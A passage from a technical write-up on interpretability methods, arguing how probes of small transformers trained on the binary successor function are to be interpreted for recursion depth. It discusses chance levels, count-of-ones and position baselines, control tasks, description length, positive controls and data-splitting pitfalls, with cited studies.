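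Depth can also be read from the carry flag. In every number, the flag is on at one more token than the recursion depth. For example, 27 has depth two, and the flag is on at three of its five tokens. If one direction in the hidden states encodes the flag, averaging the states over all tokens gives the share of tokens with the flag on, which determines the depth among numbers of equal length. A probe on the averaged states could therefore recover the depth even if no part of the network has added up the flags.

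A per-token probe for the current depth has a similar problem. Inside the recursive segment, the number of calls made so far equals the token's distance from the low end. If the probe's data contains only those tokens, the probe can succeed by reading the position.

A counter is especially hard to tell apart from a boundary search. The run of ones always starts at the low end, so counting its tokens and measuring its length give the same depth label on every input.

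A more useful comparison, missing from the t-SNE plots, is between X1 tokens inside the recursive segment and X1 tokens above the boundary. If a probe can separate the two groups at matching positions, the encoder has combined information from several tokens. In a carry-flag model, a probe should be able to do this on every token. In a boundary-search model that only marks the lowest zero, a probe should be able to recognise that token, but not separate the X1s on either side of it.

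### A precedent with nested arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to compare two explicit algorithms in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. The task was to evaluate bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers between −10 and 10, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). They trained 20 gated recurrent units, networks that update a running state, here of 15 coordinates, after reading each symbol. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine.

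A recursive algorithm would evaluate the innermost brackets first and keep the unfinished outer results on a stack. A cumulative algorithm would keep one running total, add or subtract each number as soon as it arrives, and use a stack only to remember which signs apply. After the 3 in the example above, the recursive algorithm would hold the value of the current brackets, 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative one would hold the total so far, 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

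Hupkes and colleagues wrote out these values for every step of every expression and trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict them from the states of their best network. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative algorithm and only 0.52 for the recursive one. Another classifier predicted whether the cumulative algorithm was about to add or subtract, with 0.93 accuracy on expressions of this length.

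They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative algorithm, and they were right to say "roughly". The classifiers did very well when the brackets nested to the left, as in (((8 − 5) − 7) − 2), but badly when they nested to the right. Under the cumulative algorithm, left-nested expressions should be harder, because only they require its stack of signs. They are also poor evidence for choosing between the algorithms, because all their brackets open before the first number, which makes the value of the current brackets equal to the running total at every step. The correlations over all expressions still clearly favour the cumulative algorithm, but its best results come from cases where both algorithms predict the same values.

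The successor probes had no comparison of this kind. A depth accuracy of 0.14 would be easier to interpret next to the accuracy of a probe trained on the same states to predict the carry flag or the boundary's position.

### Why the sequential states may never appear

Recurrent networks update their state at every symbol, so it makes sense to look for an algorithm's intermediate values in order. A shallow transformer doesn't have to compute them in order, or at all. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this for finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Following the rule one symbol at a time takes T steps for T symbols, and transformers usually have far fewer than T layers.

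A network can combine the effects of symbols without knowing the current state. The carry flag is an automaton with two states, on and off. It starts on at the low end, an X1 leaves it unchanged, and an X0 turns it off. A stretch of tokens therefore turns the flag off if it contains an X0 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The network can compute the effects of neighbouring stretches in parallel and then combine them, doubling the length of the stretches at each layer. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with T.

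Many automata need even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues show that a large class of them can be built from two kinds of parts, memory units and counters that reset to zero after reaching a fixed number. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. The carry flag is a simple memory unit, so one attention layer can compute it for all tokens at once. A probe would then find no layer where the flag is available for the first three bits but not for the fourth.

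A shortcut can also produce variables that the step-by-step procedure never has. To decide whether a string has an odd number of ones, a sequential procedure flips a single bit each time it reads a one. A transformer can instead add up all the ones with attention and then use its feed-forward layers to convert the sum to odd or even. A probe would find this sum, which the sequential procedure never computes. Similarly, a recursion depth that a probe can read could be a by-product of a shortcut.

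Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached an accuracy above 99% on new sequences of the same kind. One of the automata describes a walker on a line with a wall at each end. In a network trained on it, they found attention heads that pick out the most recent contact with a wall, much as their theoretical construction does. This makes a boundary search in the successor models more believable. (Zhang and colleagues write that earlier work on such shortcuts was limited to constructed models, which overlooks these experiments.)

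Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly, for a solution that needs few layers but still gives the right answer on every input of the given length. Errors arise when training finds only part of such a solution. Their networks for deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones failed when that number was rare in training, which suggests that the networks had learned to convert sums to odd or even only for common sums.

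### Separating algorithms layer by layer

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, came closest to what a successor study would need. They trained language models to follow a sequence of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and to give the arrangement after each one. Before looking at the models, they wrote down four algorithms and worked out what a probe for the arrangement should find at each layer:

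- A sequential algorithm applies one more reshuffling per layer, so the share of the sequence for which a probe succeeds should grow in a straight line.
- A parallel algorithm finishes after a fixed number of layers, so the probe should suddenly succeed on all lengths.
- An associative algorithm combines neighbouring reshufflings into longer and longer stretches, so the share should double with each layer.
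- A parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which takes only a few layers, and then finds the rest of the answer by combining stretches.

The odd-or-even value, called the parity, helps distinguish the algorithms because they differ in when it should appear. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for it and could read it in the early layers of some models, long before the full arrangement. In other models, they could read it only in the last layer or not at all. Probe accuracy for the arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth in both groups. The models were therefore of two types, associative and parity-associative, and there was no evidence for the other two algorithms.

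At about the second layer of the parity-type models, the probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third. This fits the parity account particularly well, because three objects have six arrangements, three of each parity, and someone who knew only the parity would have a one in three chance of guessing the arrangement.

Li and colleagues also intervened on the models by changing the first reshuffling in a sequence, then restoring the original hidden states for the beginning of the sequence at one layer to see whether the original answer came back. In models of the associative type, the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as the algorithm implies. Probing and intervention always classified a model as the same type. Even so, Li and colleagues describe these patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model to be using the algorithm.

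In their experiments, the order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, while Pythia models tended towards the associative type if pretrained on text and the parity type otherwise. Differences between the four probed successor models could therefore come from chance as well as from their settings.

Training data can also change where a variable appears. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) looks for the hidden variables of a sentence's parse tree in successive layers. In one setting with three layers and three levels of structure, each layer provided the information needed for the best prediction at the corresponding level. When the trees varied during training, the layers were organised completely differently.

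The successor encoder has only two layers, so a curve over layers would have just three points, counting the input vectors. Probe accuracy at each recursion depth would tell us more. If the encoder follows one recursive call per layer, a depth probe on its output should work up to a depth of about 2 and then fail. If each layer doubles the stretch of tokens that a state covers, each state can cover four tokens after two layers, so the limit should be slightly higher. A direct boundary search has no such limit, so the probe could work as well at a depth of 12 as at a depth of 2.

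### When behaviour is the better test

Some candidates make different errors even when they predict the same probe results, so it can be more useful to test the model's outputs on unusual inputs. This is the easiest way to distinguish a counter from a boundary search. A counter trained only on runs of up to three ones would have to represent and use new counts on longer runs, and the networks of Liu and colleagues did badly on counts that were not in their training data. A boundary search never forms the count, so if training included enough padding to cover all positions, it should find a boundary above eight ones as easily as one above three.

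Zhang and colleagues came close to this test when they trained models only on shallow depths. The reverse-order models performed well, which is evidence against a counter that learns what to do for each count separately. The paper's probes provide no evidence either way, because a counter and a boundary search can both produce a depth that a probe can read.

Numbers whose bits are all ones are another useful test. On these, a carry-flag model has its flag on at the 01 token, which is the information it needs to make the output one symbol longer. The natural-order models fail on these numbers, which fits a boundary search better, although a carry-flag model could also fail if such numbers were too rare in training for it to learn to use the flag at that token.

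A carry flag could also cause errors on numbers that are easy for the other candidates. Suppose the model computes each token's flag by averaging over all lower tokens to check whether any of them is an X0. In reverse order, the number 30 is X0 X1 X1 X1 01. At its top token, the single X0 makes up one-quarter of the average, and in a 41-bit number of the same form it would make up one-fortieth. If that share is too small for the model to detect, it will wrongly flip high bits. Recursion and counting would both stop at the first token, because these numbers have a recursion depth of 0. Errors on long numbers with one low zero would therefore point to a flag computed by averaging.

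Tests at unseen depths are common for other nested tasks, but a model can fail them for more than one reason. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) argues that a transformer that resolves one level of a nested logical expression per layer must fail once the levels outnumber the layers. Accuracy on deep expressions did fall towards 50%, the level of guessing. But a model can also fail because training did not find a solution that the architecture allows. In *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, Richard derived a simple decoder that completes nested parentheses at any depth, but decoders trained on the same task got worse as the test depth moved further from the training depth.

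Success at unseen depths doesn't prove recursion either. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* notes that compact shortcuts could solve its nested logic problems perfectly, although the trained models did not learn them. A boundary search is a shortcut of this kind for the successor function. On ordinary numbers, it gives the same correct outputs as a carry flag computed by sharp attention to the nearest lower X0, so no behavioural test on those numbers can distinguish them, but probing the X1 tokens on both sides of the boundary could.

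## Labels, baselines and control experiments

How to interpret a probe accuracy such as 14% depends on how common each class is in the probe's data. The input also contains cues that correlate with recursion depth, such as the number of ones, and a classifier can use these even if the encoder has computed nothing of interest. Anyone who probes a successor model therefore has to remove these cues from the data or estimate how much they contribute to accuracy, and then measure the same classifier's accuracy without the encoder.

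### Class balance and chance

If depths occur at their natural frequencies (50% for depth 0, 25% for depth 1, 12.5% for depth 2 and so on), always guessing 0 is right half the time. Guessing at random in proportion to these frequencies is right a third of the time (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on).

The papers don't describe the classes, so the 13% or 14% accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' averaged depth probes has three possible readings. If the data had these frequencies, the probes did far worse than either guess. If it had seven equally large classes, chance is one in seven, or 14.3%, and the probes performed at about chance. If it had equal shares of all 17 depths in the training range, chance is 5.9%, and 14% would be a weak but real success.

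One way to avoid this is to sample the same number of inputs for each depth. Another is to keep the natural frequencies and report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class. A constant guess then scores one divided by the number of classes, however skewed the data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy for its probes and all their controls. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports its baselines clearly and briefly, giving 20 classes and 5% chance accuracy for a probe that predicts an item's place in a list, and 82 classes and about 1.2% for a second probe.

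Sampling each depth equally soon exhausts the deep numbers. A 17-bit number has 16 free bits below its leading one, so 2^(15 − d) 17-bit numbers have depth d, for every d up to 15. There are 32,768 numbers of depth 0 and 512 of depth 6, but only 8 of depth 12. Repeating those eight adds no new examples, so a balanced dataset has to stop at a moderate depth or use longer numbers that the model still handles correctly.

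### The count of ones

The label "recursion needed" is balanced because half of all numbers are odd, but a 50% baseline is still too low. An odd number's lowest bit is a one, so on average it contains more ones than an even number of the same length, and a classifier can use this difference without knowing where the ones are.

None of the papers works out how much this cue is worth, but the calculation is short. Take a 17-bit number and let k be the number of ones among its 16 free bits. Every arrangement of k ones is equally common, so the lowest bit is a one with probability k/16. The best rule is to guess "odd" if k is above 8 and "even" if it is below, and this rule is right with probability

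0.5 + |k − 8|/16

Over all 17-bit numbers, k has the same distribution as the number of heads in 16 fair coin tosses. Its average distance from 8 is 8 × 12,870/65,536, or about 1.57, where 12,870 is the number of ways to place eight ones in 16 positions. The rule is therefore right 59.8% of the time (0.5 + 1.57/16).

The published test accuracies on this question run from 0.51 to 0.66. Of the four probes, only the natural-order model with C = 1 beats the count-of-ones rule. However, that rule's accuracy depends on input length, and we don't know how long the probe's inputs were. The rule scores 65.6% on seven-bit numbers and 56.3% on 41-bit numbers, so a result of 0.66 would be unremarkable on seven-bit inputs but quite good on 41-bit inputs.

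Scores of 0.51 and 0.52 are strange for a different reason. Even if the encoder left the input vectors unchanged, a linear probe on their average could easily apply the counting rule, because the average moves in a fixed direction as the share of X1 tokens grows. The probe may have missed this cue because it had too few examples, because padding included in the average masked it, or because the encoder's layers obscured the count. The low scores are therefore not clean evidence about recursion.

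The number of ones also helps predict depth, but only when the classes are balanced. In a 17-bit number of depth d below 16, the d lowest bits are ones, and on average half of the 15 − d bits above the boundary are ones too. The expected number of ones is therefore (15 + d)/2, which is 7.5 at depth 0 and 10.5 at depth 6. With natural frequencies, depth 0 is so common that it remains the best guess for almost every count. When depths 0 to 6 are equally common, the best guess from the count alone is right 24.0% of the time.

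| Probe data, all 17-bit numbers | Constant guess | Best guess from the count of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion needed | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Depth, natural frequencies | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Depth 0 to 6, equal classes | 14.3% | 24.0% |
| Depth 0 to 6, equal classes, matched for count | 14.3% | 14.3% |

These figures come from counting, not from any of the papers. They also change the most charitable reading of the published 14%. If Zhang and colleagues used seven equal classes of 17-bit numbers, their probes performed at chance, while counting the ones in each number would have scored ten percentage points higher.

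Recent work on language models uses the same kind of baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also trains its classifier on short character sequences from the input text instead of hidden states. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, requires the baseline to be the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. For the successor task, this would be a classifier given the input's length and the count of each symbol.

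### Matching the inputs

It is better to remove a cue than to subtract its value afterwards. The numbers 30, 29, 27 and 23 all have five bits and four ones, but their depths are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

- 30 is X0 X1 X1 X1 01
- 29 is X1 X0 X1 X1 01
- 27 is X1 X1 X0 X1 01
- 23 is X1 X1 X1 X0 01

If inputs of different depths are matched on length and symbol counts, a classifier that sees only those features has to guess. Longer numbers can be matched too. For each of the 512 17-bit numbers of depth 6, we can pick one 17-bit number at each depth from 0 to 5 with the same count of ones, without repeats. This gives 3,584 inputs in seven equal classes, and the accuracy of the counting baseline falls from 24.0% to 14.3%.

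Matching the total creates a new cue. If a depth-0 number has as many ones as a depth-6 number, it must have more of them above the boundary. In the matched set, about 70% of the free bits above the boundary are ones at depth 0, compared with 50% at depth 6. A probe on a token near the top could detect this difference. In the unmatched set, half of those bits are ones at every depth, so the new cue is absent. A convincing probe should beat its baselines on both sets.

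Length is easier to control for. A three-bit number has a depth of at most 2, so in a mixture of lengths the deep numbers tend to be long. Using a single length, or the same mixture of lengths at each depth, removes this correlation.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with sentences in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. One of their ten tasks was to predict the depth of a sentence's parse tree from a single vector for the whole sentence. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so the researchers sampled sentences to separate depth from length. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5. The task had eight classes, for depths 5 to 12, with 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing.

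A classifier given only the sentence length then scored 18.1%, and always guessing the most common class scored 17.9%, so the sampling had worked. (Constant guessing would score 12.5% with eight equal classes, so the tree-depth classes must have been somewhat uneven, although the paper describes all its datasets as balanced.) A classifier using word frequencies scored about 24%, and one using the average of ordinary word vectors scored 37.1%. The last figure surprised Conneau and colleagues because such an average ignores word order. They suggest that the word vectors contain abstract features, such as parts of speech, that give clues to sentence structure.

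This comparison is useful for the successor task because it shows that removing one confound does not bring every simple baseline down to chance. A depth probe at 35% would have scored almost twice as high as the length baseline but lower than an average of word vectors.

### Position

Token position can confound per-token probes. Suppose we label each token of a 17-bit number with the number of self-calls made on reaching it, and label tokens above the boundary "not reached". The function always reaches the lowest token, reaches the next one half the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on. A rule that uses only position, assigning "0" to the lowest token and "not reached" to every other, therefore makes about one mistake per number on average. Its accuracy is about 16 out of 17 tokens, or 94.1%.

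With labels like these, a per-token accuracy of 90% would be a failure. The remedy is to score each position separately and balance the labels within it. For the third-lowest token, for example, half of the inputs could begin with X1 X1 X1 and the other half with X0 X1 X1, X1 X0 X1 or X0 X0 X1. The third token is always X1, so only the symbols below it determine whether the recursion gets there. Zhang and colleagues' random padding helps with part of the problem by shifting the number to different absolute positions. But the distance from the low end is still a perfect cue inside the recursive segment, and an encoder that can tell padding from digits may be able to recover that distance.

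Two papers from 2026 measure how well position alone predicts the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses labels that are updated at each token, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps the whole series of labels between sequences, so the label at the tenth token comes from the tenth token of another sequence. The swap keeps any relationship between position and label but removes every other relationship between a sequence and its labels. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, and the best guess from position scored 0.2423. Probes trained on the real labels scored 1.000. On the successor labels above, the same control would score about 94%, which would show that position alone predicts most of them.

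*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for the effects of position. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run recovers the right answer. Patching works more often with early states, so position partly predicts the label. The "origin" control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying each state's position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among the states at one position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For recursion depth, the within-position control is more important because it tests whether the probe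 can distinguish reached from unreached tokens at the same position.

### The input vectors and an untrained encoder

A probe on the encoder's output may only be recovering information that was already in the input. Running the same probe on the vectors that enter the first layer, each a symbol's embedding plus a positional encoding, tests for this.

For the averaged probe, this baseline uses the average of the input vectors, which equals the average of the symbol vectors plus the average of the positional encodings. The first term depends only on how many tokens of each kind there are, and the second only on which positions the input occupies, so neither contains information about which symbol is where. At a fixed length, the baseline therefore cannot exceed the scores in the table above. If a probe on the averaged output scores well above 24% on seven equal depth classes, the encoder's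 layers must have combined symbols with positions.

If the probe instead receives the vectors of all tokens side by side, a linear classifier can compute depth from the raw input without error. With the free bits of a 17-bit number numbered from 0 at the low end to 15, the classifier can give depth class i the score 16 − i if bit i is zero and 0 otherwise. The lowest zero always gets the highest score, and its number is the depth. For the number whose bits are all ones, an extra class with a constant score of 0.5 wins. A perfect depth probe on concatenated states would therefore give no evidence about the encoder, and the input baseline has to use the same arrangement of vectors as the probe it checks.

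A per-token probe for "recursion needed" on the lowest token will succeed on the input vectors, before the encoder has computed anything, because X0 and X1 have different vectors.

An untrained encoder with the same architecture and inputs but random weights is a stricter baseline. Random layers can still mix symbols with positions, and a linear probe can use this mixture to predict the label. If the probe does no better on the trained encoder's states, training did not make the label easier to decode.

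Untrained encoders can be a surprisingly strong baseline. On tree depth, those tested by Conneau and colleagues scored from 28.5% to 46.2%, depending on the architecture. The best was a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each coordinate. It scored higher with random weights than when trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (41.6%), to predict neighbouring sentences (44.6%) or to reproduce its input (45.5%). Translation training raised the score to about 52%. A network trained to write out parse trees got 63.8%, but Conneau and colleagues say this is probably an artifact, because the same parser produced its training data and the tree-depth labels. The classifiers were small neural networks rather than linear probes, which may have helped the untrained encoders.

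This control can either randomise all the weights or keep the trained input vectors and randomise only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers have learned. For a successor model, with three digit symbols and fixed positional encodings, the two versions probably differ little. Repeating the experiment with several random initialisations is more important, since a single random encoder may be unusually good or bad.

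### Control tasks

The baselines so far concern the data and the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The states came from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

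For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs in every sentence. Representing these random tags would not help a language model predict text, so the probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

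| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The small neural network is no better than the linear probe at finding parts of speech, but it is much better at memorising random tags. This is a good argument for linear probes, though even they reached 71.2% on the random tags.

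Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

For binary numbers, the control needs to assign random labels to items that recur in the test data, as words do. A random label for each digit symbol would be trivial to learn, because there are only three. With a random label for each whole number, no probe could do better than chance on new numbers, because the numbers it had memorised would not appear again.

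One candidate is the pattern of the four lowest bits. Of the 16 patterns, eight have depth 0, four have depth 1, two have depth 2, one has depth 3, and 1111 belongs to a class for depth 4 or more. For the control task, we shuffle these 16 labels among the patterns. This keeps the class frequencies the same and the label still depends only on the four lowest bits, but the mapping from pattern to label is now arbitrary. The test numbers contain the same patterns with different high bits. If a probe does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it is reading the low bits and memorising a label for each pattern.

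High selectivity would not be enough to show that the encoder computes depth. Depth is a simple function of the low bits, as the scoring rule for concatenated vectors shows, while randomly assigned labels usually are not. A linear probe might therefore predict depth much more accurately than the control labels even if the encoder only kept the bits readable and never computed depth, so the input-vector baseline is still necessary.

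*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a similar objection to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the context, but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, which makes it a different kind of task from the one it is supposed to calibrate.

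*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects only the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the paper, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain any information about random labels. The assumption also fails in the successor case. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the states, because an encoder that preserves the low bits well will help any probe with the shuffled patterns, while one that preserves them poorly will make the same probe look more selective.

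Some later papers use the term more loosely. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still builds its control in the original two steps, assigning each word a random tag and then relabelling the whole corpus. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels on inputs, and *Inside the Loop* (2026) computes selectivity against shuffled labels. If every example gets its own random label, a probe cannot predict the labels of new examples, so its test accuracy is the chance level for that dataset. This baseline is useful, particularly when the classes are uneven or the evaluation is complicated, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

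A random-label baseline would have been enough to make the successor results interpretable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) probes a reasoning model for the answer it will eventually give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85%, and a more flexible attention-weighted probe reached 87.98%. When trained on random labels, the flexible probe scored 28.24%, which the paper treats as chance. Comparing the linear probe with this baseline is rough because the baseline comes from the flexible probe, but it still shows that the linear probe found almost nothing.

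### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort was needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both. Imagine a sender who knows the hidden states and their labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the states. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log2 p bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't have the probe yet, and transmitting it also takes bits.

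The online version of the method avoids sending the probe's weights. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model, at log2 K bits each for K classes. Both sides train the same probe on this block and use it to encode the next one, then train again on everything transmitted so far. Voita and Titov begin with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. The total is

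t · log2 K − Σ log2 p(label | state)

where t is the size of the first block, and the sum covers all later labels, each predicted by the latest probe. A label that is easy to read becomes predictable after a few examples and gives a short code. A label that the probe has to memorise stays expensive for longer.

They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with a probe that has two large hidden layers and low selectivity. On ELMo's input layer, which does not use context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

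Another control compared trained ELMo with a version that kept its input vectors but had random layers above them. For part-of-speech tags, first-layer accuracy fell only from 97.8% with the trained network to 95.7% with the random one, but the code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov report compression relative to a uniform code, which uses log2 K bits per label for K classes. With 17 recursion depth classes, that is 4.09 bits. But with natural frequencies, half the labels are 0 and a quarter are 1, and a code based on these frequencies uses an average of 2 bits per label. A probe that had learned only the frequencies would therefore appear to compress the labels by a factor of two, so the right baseline for these skewed labels is 2 bits. With seven equally frequent classes, both codes use 2.81 bits.

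Measuring a probe's description length doesn't remove confounds. The count of ones is easy to read from averaged states, so a probe that relies on it will learn quickly and get a short code for any label the count can predict. The method mainly helps when two sets of states produce similar accuracies, such as a trained and an untrained encoder that both reach 95%.

### Models in which depth is known to be present

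All of these controls guard against reading too much into a probe's success. The published successor probes failed, however, and a failure can result from mistakes in the labels, poor probe training, or padding included in the average. A positive control checks for these problems by running the same code on states known to contain the label.

Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, can provide states that are known to contain recursion depth. A short program for the successor task could mark each token that has no X0 below it, find the lowest zero and write the depth to every token. Because the programmer decides where each variable goes, depth is certain to be in the states. The probe should therefore score close to 100%, and a score of 14% would mean that something is wrong with the experiment.

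But a compiled model is an easy test, because Tracr gives each variable its own set of coordinates. A trained network may encode depth faintly, in coordinates shared with many other variables. Passing the test shows that the code works, but the probe could still miss a weak signal.

To measure how strong a depth signal must be for the probe to detect it, we can plant one in the real encoder's states. We choose a random direction for each depth class, add a small multiple of it to every state from that class, and train the probe again. We then increase the multiple step by step until the probe begins to detect depth. If the probe found no depth in the original states, we can now say that it would have detected a signal of at least this strength, relative to the spread of the states. This test doesn't require a compiler, and it uses the same data on which the probe failed.

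A study can include a positive control by accident. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on number sequences that follow one of two rules, and probed for which rule applies. All their probes were at chance in the first layer, but in the second layer of the two-layer models, probes on the feed-forward network scored between 97.8% and 99.0%. The labels, split and fitting procedure were the same for both layers, so they can't explain the failure in the first. In the successor papers, the only result close to a positive control is the natural-order decoder's 0.54 on depth, which is hard to judge without a chance level.

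### Sample size and overfitting

A two-class linear probe on the encoder's 128-dimensional states has 129 parameters, one weight per coordinate plus an offset. Fitting it to 129 examples means solving 129 linear equations with 129 unknowns, which is normally possible whatever the labels are. A training accuracy of 100% on 129 or fewer examples is therefore not evidence that the states encode the labels.

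With more examples, the effect weakens slowly. For a least-squares classifier on labels from coin tosses, the expected training accuracy is approximately

Φ(√(p/(N − p)))

where N is the number of examples, p is the number of adjustable weights, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is a rough estimate that none of the papers makes. With p = 129, it gives 65% for 1,000 examples, 54.5% for 10,000 and 51.4% for 100,000.

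The three published probes for "recursion needed" that did clearly worse in testing had training accuracies between 0.62 and 0.67, about what a probe would reach by fitting noise in a thousand examples. If they did fit noise, they had too little data to find a weak signal. This explanation doesn't fit the fourth probe unless it had more data than the others. Small samples would have been unnecessary, since inputs for this task are easy to generate.

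Regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, reduces it by penalising large weights, but a small gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe trustworthy. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe that is good at memorising words can still generalise very well, because the same words appear in the test set. Their neural-network probes became more selective with smaller hidden layers, a suitable weight penalty and, for parts of speech, fewer training sentences. Dropout, which randomly switches off coordinates during training, and early stopping did not reliably make them more selective.

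Researchers should choose the penalty strength using a third set of inputs, separate from the training and test data. The control probes should get the same treatment, or the comparison is unfair. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives each control probe the penalty selected for the corresponding real probe.

The size of the test set also matters. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 51% and 52% are indistinguishable, but 66% is clearly above 59.8%. With 100 examples, the standard error is 5 points, and even the difference between 66% and 59.8% is uncertain. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test inputs. *Shifting Mechanisms* also redraws the training inputs, refits the probe eight times and reports the spread. Voita and Titov changed only the random seed of their probe,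 which swapped the accuracy ranking of two ELMo layers.

Chen and colleagues document their probe unusually well. They drew 2,000 sequences for each rule and put half of them into the training set. They rescaled every coordinate using the training data only, then fitted a separate classifier with a standard weight penalty at each layer and token position. Their feed-forward probes had at least 2,048 coordinates and only 2,000 training sequences, so training accuracy would have been useless as evidence. The evidence has to come from test accuracy, and its strength depends on how separate the training and test sets are.

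### Keeping related inputs apart

A random split can put near-copies of the same input in both the training and the test data. Conneau and colleagues addressed this in three of their tasks. For example, when the probe had to identify the tense of the main verb, no verb form appeared as the main verb in both sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by remembering particular verbs.

In the successor task, random padding produces near-copies. Eleven with three padding tokens and eleven with five are different inputs, but they have the same label and probably similar states. All padded versions of a number should go on the same side of the train/test split.

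Neighbouring numbers cause the opposite problem, by making the test accuracy too low. The encodings of 26 (X0 X1 X0 X1 01) and 27 (X1 X1 X0 X1 01) differ in a single symbol, so their averaged states may be very close, but the two numbers have opposite labels for "recursion needed". If 26 is in the training set and 27 in the test set, a probe that has partly memorised its examples will tend to get 27 wrong. A random split of consecutive numbers could push the test accuracy towards or below 50%, although a larger dataset would have revealed a real difference. Putting both numbers of each such pair in the same set avoids this.

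Data can be held out from the probe's training or from the network's. Chen and colleagues point out that their test sequences were new to the probe but not necessarily to the transformer, and that they did not prevent overlapping sequences from appearing on both sides of the train/test split. A successor model trained on every number up to 131,072 has already processed every 17-bit number. A probe meant to show what the encoder does with numbers in general should also be tested on longer numbers that were not in the model's training data, and its accuracy should be reported separately for inputs on which the model's output is correct.

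## Averaged states, single-token states and the choice of layer

Averaged and per-token probes use the same encoder states, but a signal that is easy to detect with one can be almost undetectable with the other. Which works better depends on where the encoder stores the recursion depth.

### What the average keeps

Before the first layer, the average depends only on the symbol counts and the positions in use, as with the input-vector baseline. For example, 14, 13 and 11 in reverse order are X0 X1 X1 01, X1 X0 X1 01 and X1 X1 X0 01. Each has two X1s, one X0 and one 01 in the same four positions, so all three have the same average, although their recursion depths are 0, 1 and 2. No probe, linear or otherwise, can tell them apart, because it receives the same vector for each. There are 65,536 numbers with 17 bits, but at this stage they have only 17 different averages, one for each possible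 count of ones.

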